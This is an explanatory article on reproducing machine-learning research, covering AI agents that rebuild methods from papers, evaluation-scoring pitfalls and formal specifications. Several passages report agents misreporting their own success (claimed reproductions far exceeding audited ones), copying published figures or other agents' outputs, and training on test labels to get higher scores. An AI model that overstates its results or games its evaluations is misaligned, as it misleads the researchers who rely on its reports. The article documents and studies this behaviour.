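In the second task, the model reads a defective description, explains one defect, assigns it to one of the three classes and chooses one of ten narrower categories. An answer counts only if all three parts are correct. The score averages the success rates of the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 9.6%. Counted case by case, it got all three parts right in seven of the 163 real cases (4.3%) and described the correct defect in 26 (16.0%).

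The categories made the task much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found the correct defect in 66 cases (40.5%) when it only had to describe it, compared with 16.0% when it also had to classify it. Both figures ignore the labels, so having to produce them must have changed which defect the model chose. The 9.6% therefore understates how well this model can find a gap, and the 40.5% is a better estimate, though the model still missed most of the defects.

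An answer may be marked wrong because it names a second defect in the description that the benchmark doesn't accept. Before the final corrections, reviewers found an equally important second defect in 4.9% of the real cases, too few to explain most of the errors. Generating more answers helped little. When GPT-5.6 Sol made five attempts with the labels, the correct defect was among them in 23.3% of cases, but when it had to choose one of the five, it was right in only 8.0%.

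Human readers did better but also missed many defects. Two researchers with machine-learning experience tried 50 of the real cases, and a third settled their disagreements. They scored 52% on the second task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.6% on the full set under the same strict rules.

In the third task, the model sees the defect and must write either a question for the original researchers or an instruction to inspect a particular source. The response succeeds if it addresses the defect, would obtain enough information to settle it, and doesn't assume an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 80.6% of the time, again averaged over categories, and 13.6% of the time when it had to find the defect itself first. Most of the remaining failures were incomplete questions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol asked which of two inputs should receive some extra variables, but not about a setting that one of those inputs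 requires.

### What the missing detail is worth

Ma and colleagues also measured the effect of answering the question. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 50 of the defective real descriptions into full implementation plans, and people who didn't know how each plan was produced judged whether it was ready to use. Seven of the 50 plans (14%) were ready when the model had no help, and 49 (98%) were ready when it also received the defect and its answer. A model can be expected to include an answer it has been given, so the result is more useful as a check on the benchmark. It suggests that the known defect was the main obstacle in these descriptions.

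A smaller test with 20 artificial defects included running the code. Programs written without the missing detail ran in 14 cases but implemented the intended detail in only six. When the detail was supplied, 19 ran and 18 implemented it correctly. So at least eight of the 14 programs that ran without the detail computed something other than the intended method, with no error message.

Sometimes the missing detail is elsewhere in the paper. Ma and colleagues chose 20 such cases, told GPT-5.6 Sol what was missing and let it search the full paper. It recovered the detail in nine cases, but cited a passage that supported its answer in only five of those.

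### Reported gaps and unreported ones

These datasets show what kinds of gaps exist, but not how common each kind is. A gap appears in them only if somebody noticed it and wrote about it publicly, so they leave out people who gave up without filing an issue. Ma and colleagues also excluded questions without a documented answer. Both datasets rely mostly on papers with public code, but implementers depend most on the text when a paper has no public code.

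The source of the reports also affects which types appear. In the SciCoQA data, the paper omits a step in about 10% of cases from GitHub issues and 50% of cases from reproducibility reports, so the overall figure of 32% mostly reflects how many cases came from each source. The two datasets also draw on some of the same reproducibility reports, so they aren't independent evidence about which gaps are typical.

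Systematic searches give a better estimate of how common gaps are. Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted 129 mismatches in 20 papers, or about 6.5 per paper, by combining those already known with those that three models found and the researchers confirmed. The original collection averaged 1.3 per paper. Those 20 papers were already known to contain a mismatch, so a typical paper may have fewer. The 20 conference papers that Liu and colleagues searched averaged at least 2.3. Ma and colleagues looked for gaps in the text alone, in 24 research proposals that a language model had written and researchers had later carried out. They looked for at most one gap in each proposal and confirmed one in seven of the 24. These samples are small, but they suggest that most gaps go unreported.

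### When the scoring program is the gap

A paper can describe its method completely without specifying how to score the results. Masters and colleagues cite a language model, LLaMA-65B, that scored 63.7 on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, under one evaluation program and 48.8 under another, with identical parameters. The two programs presented the questions differently and extracted answers from the model's output differently. For Mistral's models, changing the wording around the questions moved the MMLU score by up to 24.6 points.

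In these comparisons the model received different text, so its answers could change as well as its scores. To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, Masters and colleagues rescored saved outputs under different rules. The largest change was on MLE-Bench, which tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions. The success rate there was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, a test of tool use, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks when the grader changed.

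Their audit of 50 popular training and evaluation repositories, from May 2026, found that failed runs are a common source of such differences. A run can fail because the model answered wrongly, but also because a server crashed or the grader couldn't read the answer. Suppose an agent solves 48 of 100 tasks and 20 others crash. A program that counts crashes as failures reports 48%, and one that drops them reports 60%. The audit divided the repositories into 51 entries, because one handled failures in two ways. In 11 entries, the code counted such failures in the score without any notice. In 31 it dropped them without a visible count, and in nine it logged them somewhere other than next to the score.

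The audit also lists 37 cases in which two programs gave different measurements for the same or comparable work, including costs and running times as well as scores. For example, two ways of counting tokens for the same model request differed by a factor of two, and one round of GRPO training took 3.1 times as long in one library as in another on matched hardware. These cases came from public documentation and discussions, so they too show what can go wrong but not how often.

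Someone rebuilding a method can easily mistake a scoring difference for a training error. If the rebuilt model scores 49 where the paper reports 64, they would naturally search the training code for a mistake, but a gap of that size can come entirely from the evaluation program, as it did with LLaMA-65B.

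## What happens when AI agents rebuild methods from papers?

A language model can read a paper for gaps, and it can also work as an agent that writes the program the paper describes, runs it and compares the results with the published ones. This makes many separate rebuilds of one paper affordable, whereas human programmers can take months over a single one. In *RECLAIM*, a September 2026 test of agents on 100 machine-learning papers, the average run cost $12.21, including computer time. It takes 22 implementers to have a 90% chance of seeing an interpretation that one in ten people adopts, and 22 runs at that price would cost about $270.

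That calculation assumes that agents are competent enough for a failed rebuild to reveal something about the paper, and that their readings of the paper vary as much as people's do.

### Scores for rebuilding a whole paper

The best-known early test of competence was OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), in which agents had to rebuild 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference without the authors' code. Each paper's authors helped write its marking scheme. The schemes contained 8,316 small items, such as whether the program measures a certain distance in the way the paper describes. The *PaperBench* team used a language model for the marking, after comparing its marks with human ones. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), the best agent at first scored 27% and human experts 41%. The Decoder reported that Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max had reached 93% by August 2026.

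The marks include partial credit, so a score of 93 doesn't mean the agent obtained 93% of the papers' results. The papers are also old enough to have been in a 2026 model's training data, along with any code the authors released.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) is a newer test with 93 tasks from across the sciences. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the marks on average but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. It scored higher on building the model (73%) and running it (69%) than on confirming the paper's findings (53%).

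Agents also get better at replication with training. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, on replication tasks. The model then beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it had not seen.

### One result per paper, fixed in advance

The *RECLAIM* team measured success more strictly. For each of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, they picked the cheapest experiment that still supports the main claim and fixed the number the agent had to reach. For one paper on image classification, that number was an accuracy of 79.42%. The agent received the paper, everything the authors had released and a budget of computer time. The team then sorted the papers into three tiers by what the authors had released:

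| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 (15%) |

Only the last row measures rebuilding from a description. The drop from 41% to 15% cannot be attributed to missing code alone, because each tier contains different papers. Authors who release nothing may also write less complete papers or run experiments that are harder to repeat. With so few papers, chance alone could easily produce the fall from 41% to 27%. It would rarely produce a fall from 41% to 12%, the share of papers without code that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced.

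The team tested four agents once per paper and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents would probably do better. *PAPERBENCHX*, which uses different tasks, suggests that full reproductions are still uncommon even for GPT-6 Astra.

For anyone who wants to use agents to find gaps in papers, the kinds of failure matter more than the success rates. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Thirty-eight of those runs were among the 132 on papers without code. Of the rest of the 132, 24 ran the wrong experiment, 13 succeeded, and 15 ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target. Those 15 are the most likely to point to a gap in the paper, but the team could not tell gaps from agent errors or from differences in seeds and hardware, because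 no person had repeated the experiments on the same machines.

The agents also gave up early, using on average 29% of their allotted computer time in unsuccessful runs. Raff's successes often took months of intermittent work, so an agent's failure is weaker evidence against a paper than a failure by Raff. In successful runs, the agents usually checked each new component against a figure in the paper before starting the compute-heavy part.

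Agents' reports of their own success are unreliable. The four agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor, a separate language model that inspected logs and outputs, found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor found 27.

### Several rebuilds of the same paper

With one run per paper, *RECLAIM* can't show whether two rebuilds of a paper would agree. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, ran agents twelve times on four papers that use machine learning to solve scientific problems, such as finding the equation behind a set of measurements. The agents received each paper's source files but could not use the original code. Each agent first listed the results it had to reproduce, called targets, and then wrote programs for them. A target counted as matched only if the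 agent had recorded the run that produced it, a comparison with the paper and its place in the final report. Hans and Bilionis added these checks because agents sometimes copied a figure from the paper or substituted another method.

All twelve runs finished and matched all 158 targets. This is weaker evidence that the four descriptions were good enough than it may seem, because the agents chose the rule for accepting each match, and the rules differed between runs. If one agent accepts a coefficient within 10% of the published value and another requires 1%, both can report a match. The runs also differed in how they divided the same paper into targets, how close they came to the published numbers, and how many earlier attempts they discarded. The perfect score therefore shows agreement on the conclusions, by standards the agents set for themselves. Hans and Bilionis told the agents to treat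 missing details as hypotheses to test and record, which helps a rebuild succeed and leaves a list of the gaps the agent noticed.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, organised a much larger and looser experiment in the summer of 2026. It invited people to have their agents reproduce papers accepted at ICML 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that after 19 days there were 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about three per paper. Automated judges found that 266 papers were fully reproduced and that separate teams reached conflicting results on 242.

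Those 242 papers would be a good place to look for gaps, but a conflict doesn't prove that a paper is ambiguous. Some tests ran at a smaller scale than the original, which can change a result by itself. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participating agents, told them to attempt an independent reproduction even for papers without released code, so the logbooks probably mix rebuilds with reruns of released code.

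### Agents that analyse the same data

The most informative experiments come from outside machine learning, in social science and finance. Researchers there have long known that teams given the same dataset and question reach different answers, and agents now make such studies easy to repeat. The programs are usually statistical analyses without a long, random training run, so differences in results are easier to trace to choices in the code.

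Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, varying amounts of the original material from a 2014 study of immigration and public support for social policy, and asked them to recompute 72 of its estimates. Given only the description of the methods, Claude Code matched the published direction and statistical significance of 68.6% of the estimates, and Codex matched 77.8%. About 1% or less of the estimates matched to three decimals. Given the original code, the agents reproduced all the published results except one significance marker, which the 2014 study had misprinted.

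Alizadeh and colleagues traced the remaining errors mainly to four choices about the survey data that neither the paper nor its supplement mentions. One was how to handle people who did not answer the question about household income, whom the data file records as 999,996. A program that treats this number as an income has a bug, since nine people earning 30,000 and one non-answer would then average about 127,000. But dropping these people and estimating their incomes are both defensible, and the text doesn't specify which to use. The other choices were which people count as self-employed, how to group education levels and which country to use as the baseline. Together, these choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people per outcome.

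Knowing the published results helped one agent find the missing choices. Given the statistical model and these results as well, but still no code, Codex matched 39.4% of the estimates exactly on average. Two of its five runs matched at least 95.8%, while others matched almost none. The successful runs had probably found the estimation and rounding conventions of Stata, the statistics package the original authors used. Claude Code stayed below 1%.

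Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, hid the published results from the agents because agents in early trials often copied them. In the final version, a language model extracted the methods from each paper, and the agents used them and the original data to fill in blank copies of the paper's tables. People had already checked that the original code for all 48 papers, from economics and political science, reproduces the published numbers, so a mismatch had to come from the text, the data or the agent.

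The three best agents' coefficients had the same sign as the published ones 85 to 91% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. For the best agent, GPT-5.4, more than 80% of the coefficients fell within the usual margin of error of the published ones. Kohler and colleagues then had another agent compare each program with the original code to explain the errors. It attributed most of them to papers that described the method incompletely or in conflict with the code, and fewer to agents misreading or ignoring the description. That fits the findings of Alizadeh and colleagues, but a language model made these judgements, and even people find it hard to tell whether a paper was unclear or its reader careless.

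### One choice behind most of the spread

In November 2026 Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, set 150 agents to work on a single set of trading data, about seven billion records for a large US stock fund from 2015 to 2024. Each agent separately estimated how six features of the market had changed per year. Gao and Xiao then looked for the choice that best explained why the estimates differed:

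| Feature | Spread across agents (points per year) | Spread among agents that made the same choice | Choice that explains most | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59 | Which measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
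| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 | How to weight trades | 14% |

The spread here is the width of the middle half of the estimates. In the price-impact row, the same-choice figure excludes one small group of agents.

Trading volume shows how a single word can cause most of a disagreement. If a fund's price rises by 10% a year and people trade the same number of shares, volume grows by 10% a year in dollars but doesn't grow in shares. Both are ordinary meanings of "volume", and agents that chose the same one agreed almost exactly.

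The choice explains only 21% of the variance for volatility, but agents that made the same choice agreed closely. A few extreme estimates probably account for much of that variance. For market efficiency, agents that made the same choice differed about as much as the whole group, so a clearer sentence about that choice would have reduced the disagreement only a little. For realised spread, agents that weighted trades the same way differed clearly less than the whole group, but still by 1.26 to 3.26 points, so specifying the weighting would have removed only part of the disagreement.

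A small choice could also reverse the answer. Many agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how strongly one price change predicts the next. Some used its signed value and others its absolute value, and the two can move in opposite directions. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, the signed value rises but the absolute value falls. The median trend was +1.6% a year in one group and −0.6% in the other.

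The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The human study it imitates involved 343 researchers and, by Gao and Xiao's estimate, 27 years of work.

### Agents that fill a gap the same way

Language models learn from much the same text, so several agents may fill a gap in a paper's description with the same conventional choice. Their programs then agree, which hides the gap. The interceptor experiment showed that programs written by agents also tend to fail on the same inputs, but a shared interpretation is harder to spot than a shared failure because nothing goes visibly wrong.

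The 150 trading agents came from two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and each model tended to choose different measures. Much of the spread in the estimates therefore came from differences between the two models, and an experiment with only one of them would have shown less disagreement. Even with both models combined, the agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams.

Alizadeh and colleagues found more variety when they gave each agent the original survey data and asked it to test the hypothesis in its own way. Over 20 runs, Codex tried a set of models about as varied as that of 20 human teams, and Claude Code produced nearly three times as many estimates as Codex. But one run can try dozens of models, so the number of estimates partly reflects effort. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, which Claude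 Code used in 70% of its runs. Even a hundred runs of Codex alone would therefore rarely include logistic regression.

Extra runs of one model therefore can't replace runs of other models, and even models from several developers may share conventions learned from the same textbooks and code. Training agents to replicate papers could make the problem worse. If the training rewards agents for matching what the original researchers did, as a marking scheme based on their paper might, they get better at guessing unstated choices. This helps them reproduce results but makes them less useful for finding out what a paper leaves open.

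Disagreement between agents doesn't have this weakness. If two agents read a sentence differently and both readings fit the text, the description is ambiguous, whatever the models have in common.

### Agents that remember the code

An agent can also fill a gap in a paper's description because it has seen the original program. Popular machine-learning code is public and widely copied, so it is probably in the training data of most language models. For example, an agent writing PPO "from the paper" might set Adam's ε to 10⁻⁵, the value that Baselines uses and the paper omits. Forbidding the agent to open the code doesn't prevent this if the agent learned the code in training.

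Some of the most impressive results involve well-known methods. The four papers in Hans and Bilionis's study include two on physics-informed neural networks, which learn solutions that obey a physical equation, and one on a popular method for discovering equations from data. All three date from 2016 or 2017, and many people have published programs for them since. Success on such papers is weak evidence of how an agent would do with a new method that nobody else has implemented.

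*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested directly for memory by removing the identifying details from the code and data of published studies and asking agents to name the title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code named all four correctly for only 11.1% of the papers. This is some evidence against simple recall, but a test this strict makes memory look rare. An agent that knew the title but not the year would count as a failure, and a model could remember how a program handles missing data without remembering which journal published the study.

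Choosing papers that the models can't have seen is a better safeguard. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before their models' knowledge cutoff of August 2025 with five published afterwards. Groups that small can reveal only a large effect. The papers without code in *RECLAIM* offer protection too, because no official program existed for a model to learn. In *RECLAIM*'s other two tiers, a remembered fix would count as a success. An organiser can also look in an agent's program for unusual details missing from the paper. An odd constant that matches the original program is a strong sign of recall, but a common default isn't.

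Agents can also find the answer while they work. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents found and copied other agents' outputs on the same machine, so the researchers ran each agent in an isolated container. Later, the researchers showed every agent the five top-rated reports, and the estimates moved much closer together, mainly because the agents imitated the reports. Written comments from AI reviewers had barely changed the spread of the estimates.

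### Separating ambiguity from noise

Even with a perfectly clear description, runs of the same agent would differ. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times with identical instructions and data. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. For a typical combination, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. Retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation came from differences in the agents' code.

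Improving a program is a more open task than following a paper, so rebuilds of a precise method should vary less. Even so, the result shows that the spread between agents' programs does not measure ambiguity. It also casts doubt on comparisons with few runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that telling their combinations apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. Their audit found that agents broke the rules on using data in ten of the 312 runs, for example by training on the test labels they were given for checking their work. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores, so choosing the best programs by score alone would have selected ones that broke the rules.

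Agents make it practical to test whether differences between reimplementations come from ambiguity in the paper or from noise. Suppose a paper doesn't specify whether to sum or average the loss over a batch. An organiser could give 20 runs the original text and 20 runs the same text with one added sentence saying which to use. If six of the first 20 programs summed the loss and none of the second 20 did, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. Carelessness would affect both groups alike, so the difference must come from the added sentence. At *RECLAIM*'s average price, the 40 runs would cost about $490. Ma and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they supplied the missing details for 20 artificial defects.

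This test is harder to run with people, because each new version of the text needs new teams. An agent can start every run with no memory of the last one, and the organiser can keep its software the same, block its internet access and record every step. Gao and Xiao used agents to vary the choices deliberately instead of leaving the variation to chance. One agent listed the defensible choices in a published study, a second discarded the invalid ones and a third ran the remaining combinations. Across ten published studies and 1,755 estimates, the choices most able to overturn a conclusion were mostly ones the papers didn't mention. The process cost tens of dollars per paper.

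The organiser still has to decide what counts as a result before the agents start. In one set of runs in the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. If a separate program had applied a rule fixed in advance to those estimates, the verdict would have been nearly the same under both instructions.

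## Can a specification be written that settles the behaviour?

Agents can find the choices a paper left open, but only after it is published. Researchers have also tried to leave fewer choices open from the start by using complete pseudocode, definitions that a computer can check, reference programs, and rules about what a program's results must look like.

### Complete pseudocode

Phuong and Hutter (2022) wrote pseudocode for the transformer in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, complaining that nobody seemed to have published any in the five years since the architecture was introduced. Their pseudocode for GPT, including training and text generation, takes fewer than 50 lines, compared with about 2,000 for a self-contained C program.

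The pseudocode settles choices that prose often leaves out. For example, transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers that represent each token. GPT-2 applies it before each attention step, and BERT, another early language model, applies it afterwards. "A transformer with layer normalisation" could mean either, but the pseudocode shows where the normalisation goes.

Phuong and Hutter's specification leaves other things open. The starting parameters are an input, as they are in Adam's pseudocode. The training loop is exact, but it uses plain gradient descent on one text at a time, in dataset order, and hardly anyone trains a transformer this way. Phuong and Hutter note that most people use Adam, and they list batches, learning-rate schedules and weight initialisation as "tricks" without defining them. Their layer normalisation also has no small constant in the denominator,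 so a token whose vector entries are all equal gives 0/0.

The gaps return when they describe a variant in words. They write that GPT-3 is a larger GPT-2 with sparse attention, in which each token uses only a subset of the context, but they don't specify which subset.

Precise pseudocode can also differ from the original algorithm. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer marked each token's position with sine waves of different lengths, and set the longest wave using the constant 10,000. Phuong and Hutter's formula uses the maximum length of the text instead. If that maximum is 512, the longest sine wave has a value of 0.84 at position 512 in their formula and about 0.05 in the original. Independent programs that followed their formula would therefore produce the same values as one another, but not those of the original program.

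### Machine-checked definitions

A proof assistant is a programming language in which people can also state theorems about their programs and have a computer check the proofs. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, used one called Lean. They show how it works with a small program that should compute the slope of the function log(1 + eˣ). Their deliberately wrong first attempt returns 1/(1 + eˣ). When they try to prove it correct, Lean reduces the claim to

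1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false for most x, so the proof fails, and the right-hand side is correct. Testing the program at x = 0 would not have revealed the mistake, because both sides equal 0.5 there.

Their full system, Certigrad, computes gradients for models that draw random numbers. Its main specification is a single equation:

average of the sampled gradients = gradient of the average loss

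Selsam and colleagues proved that their program satisfies its specification for every model that meets certain conditions. Working on the proof exposed two errors in the program. It also exposed conditions missing from the specification, such as the requirement that each step of the model has a unique name.

Programs that behave quite differently can satisfy the same equation. Suppose a model draws z from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and its loss is z². The average loss is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. A program could return either 2z or z²(z − θ) as its gradient estimate, and both are correct because both average 2θ. But at θ = 1 their variances are 4 and 30, so training would be much noisier with the second. Certigrad includes separately proved transformations that make a noisy model less noisy, but its main equation doesn't require their use.

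The proof also assumes exact real numbers and a correct matrix library, and the main theorem does not cover the Adam updates that Selsam and colleagues used for training. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Certigrad's loss fell at the same rate as the same model's loss in TensorFlow.

A formal definition can be much more precise than Certigrad's equation. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) defines a neural network in Lean as a function, one operation at a time, including details such as the attention mask, which controls which tokens the model can use. It can even define 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, so that a network has exactly one correct output for each input. The bit-level arithmetic is slow. One stage of a search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic. TorchLean can run operations faster on a graphics processor,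 but George and colleagues treat the agreement between the graphics processor code and the definition as an assumption to test.

They also warn that a proof can be valid even if the network it describes has the wrong mask. Lean can check that a program matches a definition, but a person still has to check that the definition matches the intended method.

Much of the formal work on learning algorithms proves properties and doesn't try to fix every step. For example, *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports 7,384 lines of Lean about one optimization method. The checked statements include the construction of the method's coefficients and a bound on its error. The construction determines the coefficients, but many different methods could satisfy the same bound.

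### Reference programs

Publishing a program and declaring it the standard settles every choice, including the accidental ones, but nothing in the program shows which ones those are.

Schedule-Free AdamW, an optimizer that needs no learning-rate schedule, computes gradients at one set of parameters and uses another set, a running average, for the finished model. An early implementation won a track of AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that its batch normalisation collected the stored means and variances at the gradient parameters but applied them to the averaged ones. A new version recalculates them at the averaged parameters every third step. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the old version's accuracy swung up and down, while the new one trained stably. The new version also changed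 the weight decay and the averaging formula, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fix.

Kasimbeg and colleagues call the new version more faithful to the published method. They can judge this only because a published method exists. If the old program had been the standard, its departure from that method would have been correct by definition.

A reference program also depends on other software. AlgoPerf's organisers had to turn off a fast routine in JAX, Google's numerical library, because it computed gradients incorrectly. A reference program that called the routine before then would have made the incorrect gradients part of the standard.

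### Rules about results: MLPerf

MLPerf Training measures how quickly computer systems can train a given model to a target quality. Its organiser, MLCommons, publishes reference programs and rules, but competitors usually have to rewrite the programs for their own hardware. According to Mattson (2020), they may adjust only the listed hyperparameters, within the allowed values. They must then run the benchmark a required number of times and submit the logs and the code.

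According to a 2021 talk by David Kanter of MLCommons, the stricter of the MLPerf benchmark's two divisions, called Closed, requires the new program to be mathematically equivalent to the reference model. A competitor may therefore add up a sum in a different order, which changes only the rounding, but may not replace a layer with one that needs less computation.

Equivalence is hard to confirm by reading code, so MLPerf also checks how fast the model learns. Its reference convergence points record how much training the reference program needs to reach the target. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* explains that these points set a lower limit on training, and a program checks for submissions that learn faster than the reference. In the v5.1 round, AMD could change only the batch size, learning rate and warm-up length for one language-model benchmark, and its choices had to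 fit the reference points.

According to its *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLCommons adjusts a result to the expected number of epochs (passes through the data) if it took fewer than the reference with the same hyperparameters. If the reference needs 3 epochs and a competitor's program reaches the target after 2.7 epochs and 100 minutes, the adjusted time is 100 × 3/2.7, or 111 minutes. Because luck affects training, competitors also submit several runs. MLCommons drops the fastest and slowest, averages the rest, and estimates the remaining uncertainty at roughly 2.5% for image benchmarks and 5% for most others.

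This test suits a speed competition between computers, where someone might gain speed by changing the task, but it is a weak test of whether two programs implement the same algorithm. A program with a bug that slows learning would pass, and so would one that computes different updates but happens to need the same number of epochs.

### One fully specified algorithm in two frameworks

AlgoPerf fixes the models and hardware and lets competitors change the training algorithm. An entry consists of five functions, which update the parameters, set up the optimizer, choose the data, set the batch size and prepare the model for scoring. In the self-tuning track, the entry must handle nine tasks without task-specific settings other than the batch size. The entry has to run as submitted, so competitors cannot leave the learning rate to be tuned later.

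This is about as complete as a specification of a training algorithm gets, but it did not settle the results across frameworks. In the September 2026 results, the new Schedule-Free AdamW came first of 13 entries in PyTorch and fifth in JAX, although the two versions share their main hyperparameters. The table shows how long each version took to reach the target, as a share of the time allowed. A dash means it didn't reach the target.

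| Task | PyTorch | JAX |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Translation | 0.43 | – |
| Speech recognition, Conformer | 0.85 | – |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech | 0.76 | – |
| Language modelling | – | 0.32 |
| Image classification, ViT | – | 0.88 |
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | – | – |

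Kasimbeg and colleagues think the cause is that the same work takes different amounts of time in the two frameworks. This fits much of the evidence. On DeepSpeech, a training step was about 5.5 times faster in PyTorch, partly because the organisers had turned off the faulty JAX routine. On ViT, a PyTorch step took about 1.7 times as long as a JAX step. The JAX version needed 164,206 steps to reach the ViT target, and the PyTorch version had time for only about 110,000.

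The two programs may differ in what they compute as well as in speed. On ViT, the PyTorch runs levelled off at about 65% accuracy, short of the 77% target, whereas a slower copy of the same algorithm would normally still be improving when time ran out.

### Should researchers publish the program or the idea?

Many researchers want every paper to come with its code and exact settings, because undocumented choices can decide the result. PPO's lead over TRPO is one case, and AlgoPerf has another. Its second-placed entry was called AdEMAMix, after an optimizer that adds a slow average of past gradients to AdamW's faster one and phases it in over a warm-up. The entry set this warm-up to 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only between about 8,000 and 113,000. The slow average never had much effect, so Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded that the program was practically AdamW. An entry that did use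 the slow average came twelfth. Without the code, people reading a description would have credited AdEMAMix with second place.

Shared code also makes comparisons fairer. Moreau and colleagues point out that researchers often have to rebuild older methods to compare them with their own, which is tedious and easy to get wrong if the original paper omits details. Their framework stores the problem, the data and each solution method in separate files. Someone with a new method can add it as one file and compare it with versions of the older methods that others have already checked.

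The opposing view is that a result that appears in only one program isn't a finding about the method. Chris Drummond defended this view in "Replicability is not Reproducibility" (2009), arguing that repeating an experiment exactly adds little because a repeat is informative only to the extent that it differs from the original. In "A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility" (2022), Edward Raff and Andrew Farris argued that conferences should not force researchers to submit code, since there was little evidence that this made research more reproducible. On this view, rebuilding from a looser description is a better test, because every rebuild changes the accidental details, and if the result still appears, those details probably didn't cause it.

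Castro cites a case that supports the sceptics. One team reported that its method, SimPLe, beat the older algorithm Rainbow when both had only a short time to learn Atari games. Another team then showed that Rainbow was significantly better when properly tuned. Rerunning the first team's code would have reproduced the misleading comparison.

The two sides are mostly defending different kinds of claim. A claim about a program, such as "This program reached the translation target in 43% of the time allowed", can be checked only with the code, the framework and the hardware. A claim about an idea, such as "Averaging the parameters removes the need for a learning-rate schedule", should hold in any competent implementation. A paper can make both kinds of claim but should separate them, as the AlgoPerf results show. Schedule-Free AdamW reached the target in both frameworks on three tasks, which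 is some support for the idea. On the five tasks where only one version succeeded, the results so far support only a claim about that version.

Publishing the code is largely compatible with marking which parts of it belong to the idea. But public code makes later rebuilds less independent. To avoid this, another team could rebuild the method from the text before the code is released, though few researchers have the time or money to do so.

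### Practical measures

**Measure the choices.** A list of settings is more useful if it includes how much each one matters. Kasimbeg and colleagues provide this for Muon, an optimizer that handles a layer's parameters as a matrix and needs expensive matrix calculations. They changed one thing at a time:

| Version of Muon | AlgoPerf score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| JAX | 0.285 | |
| PyTorch, same hyperparameters | 0.297 | +0.012 |
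| Matrix calculations divided among processors | 0.314 | +0.017 |
| New hyperparameters | 0.423 | +0.109 |
| Matrix calculations no longer divided | 0.383 | −0.040 |

The hyperparameters mattered far more than the framework, so someone rebuilding Muon should copy those first. Dividing the calculations improved the result by 0.017 with the old hyperparameters and by 0.040 with the new ones, so giving a single figure for each choice can mislead.

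Some choices are easy to overlook because everyone makes them. Castro recommends that reinforcement-learning papers report the discount factors used in both training and scoring. Agents are usually trained to maximise discounted rewards, but Atari scores count every point in full, so the training objective differs from the one researchers measure.

A specification is more precise if it names the variant of an algorithm. MLPerf's 2020 rules allowed "Adam or Lazy Adam" for translation. Lazy Adam skips parameters that the current batch didn't reach, and many papers would call both versions "Adam". AlgoPerf similarly labels its second-placed entry as equivalent to AdamW, so that readers don't mistake the result for a success of AdEMAMix.

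A paper can publish a short list of test inputs and the exact updates they should produce. For Adam with its default settings, two gradients are enough to expose several common differences between implementations. In the table, the first gradient is 10⁻⁶ and the second is zero. Each entry is the distance the parameter moves, as a multiple of the learning rate.

| Program | Step 1 | Step 2 |
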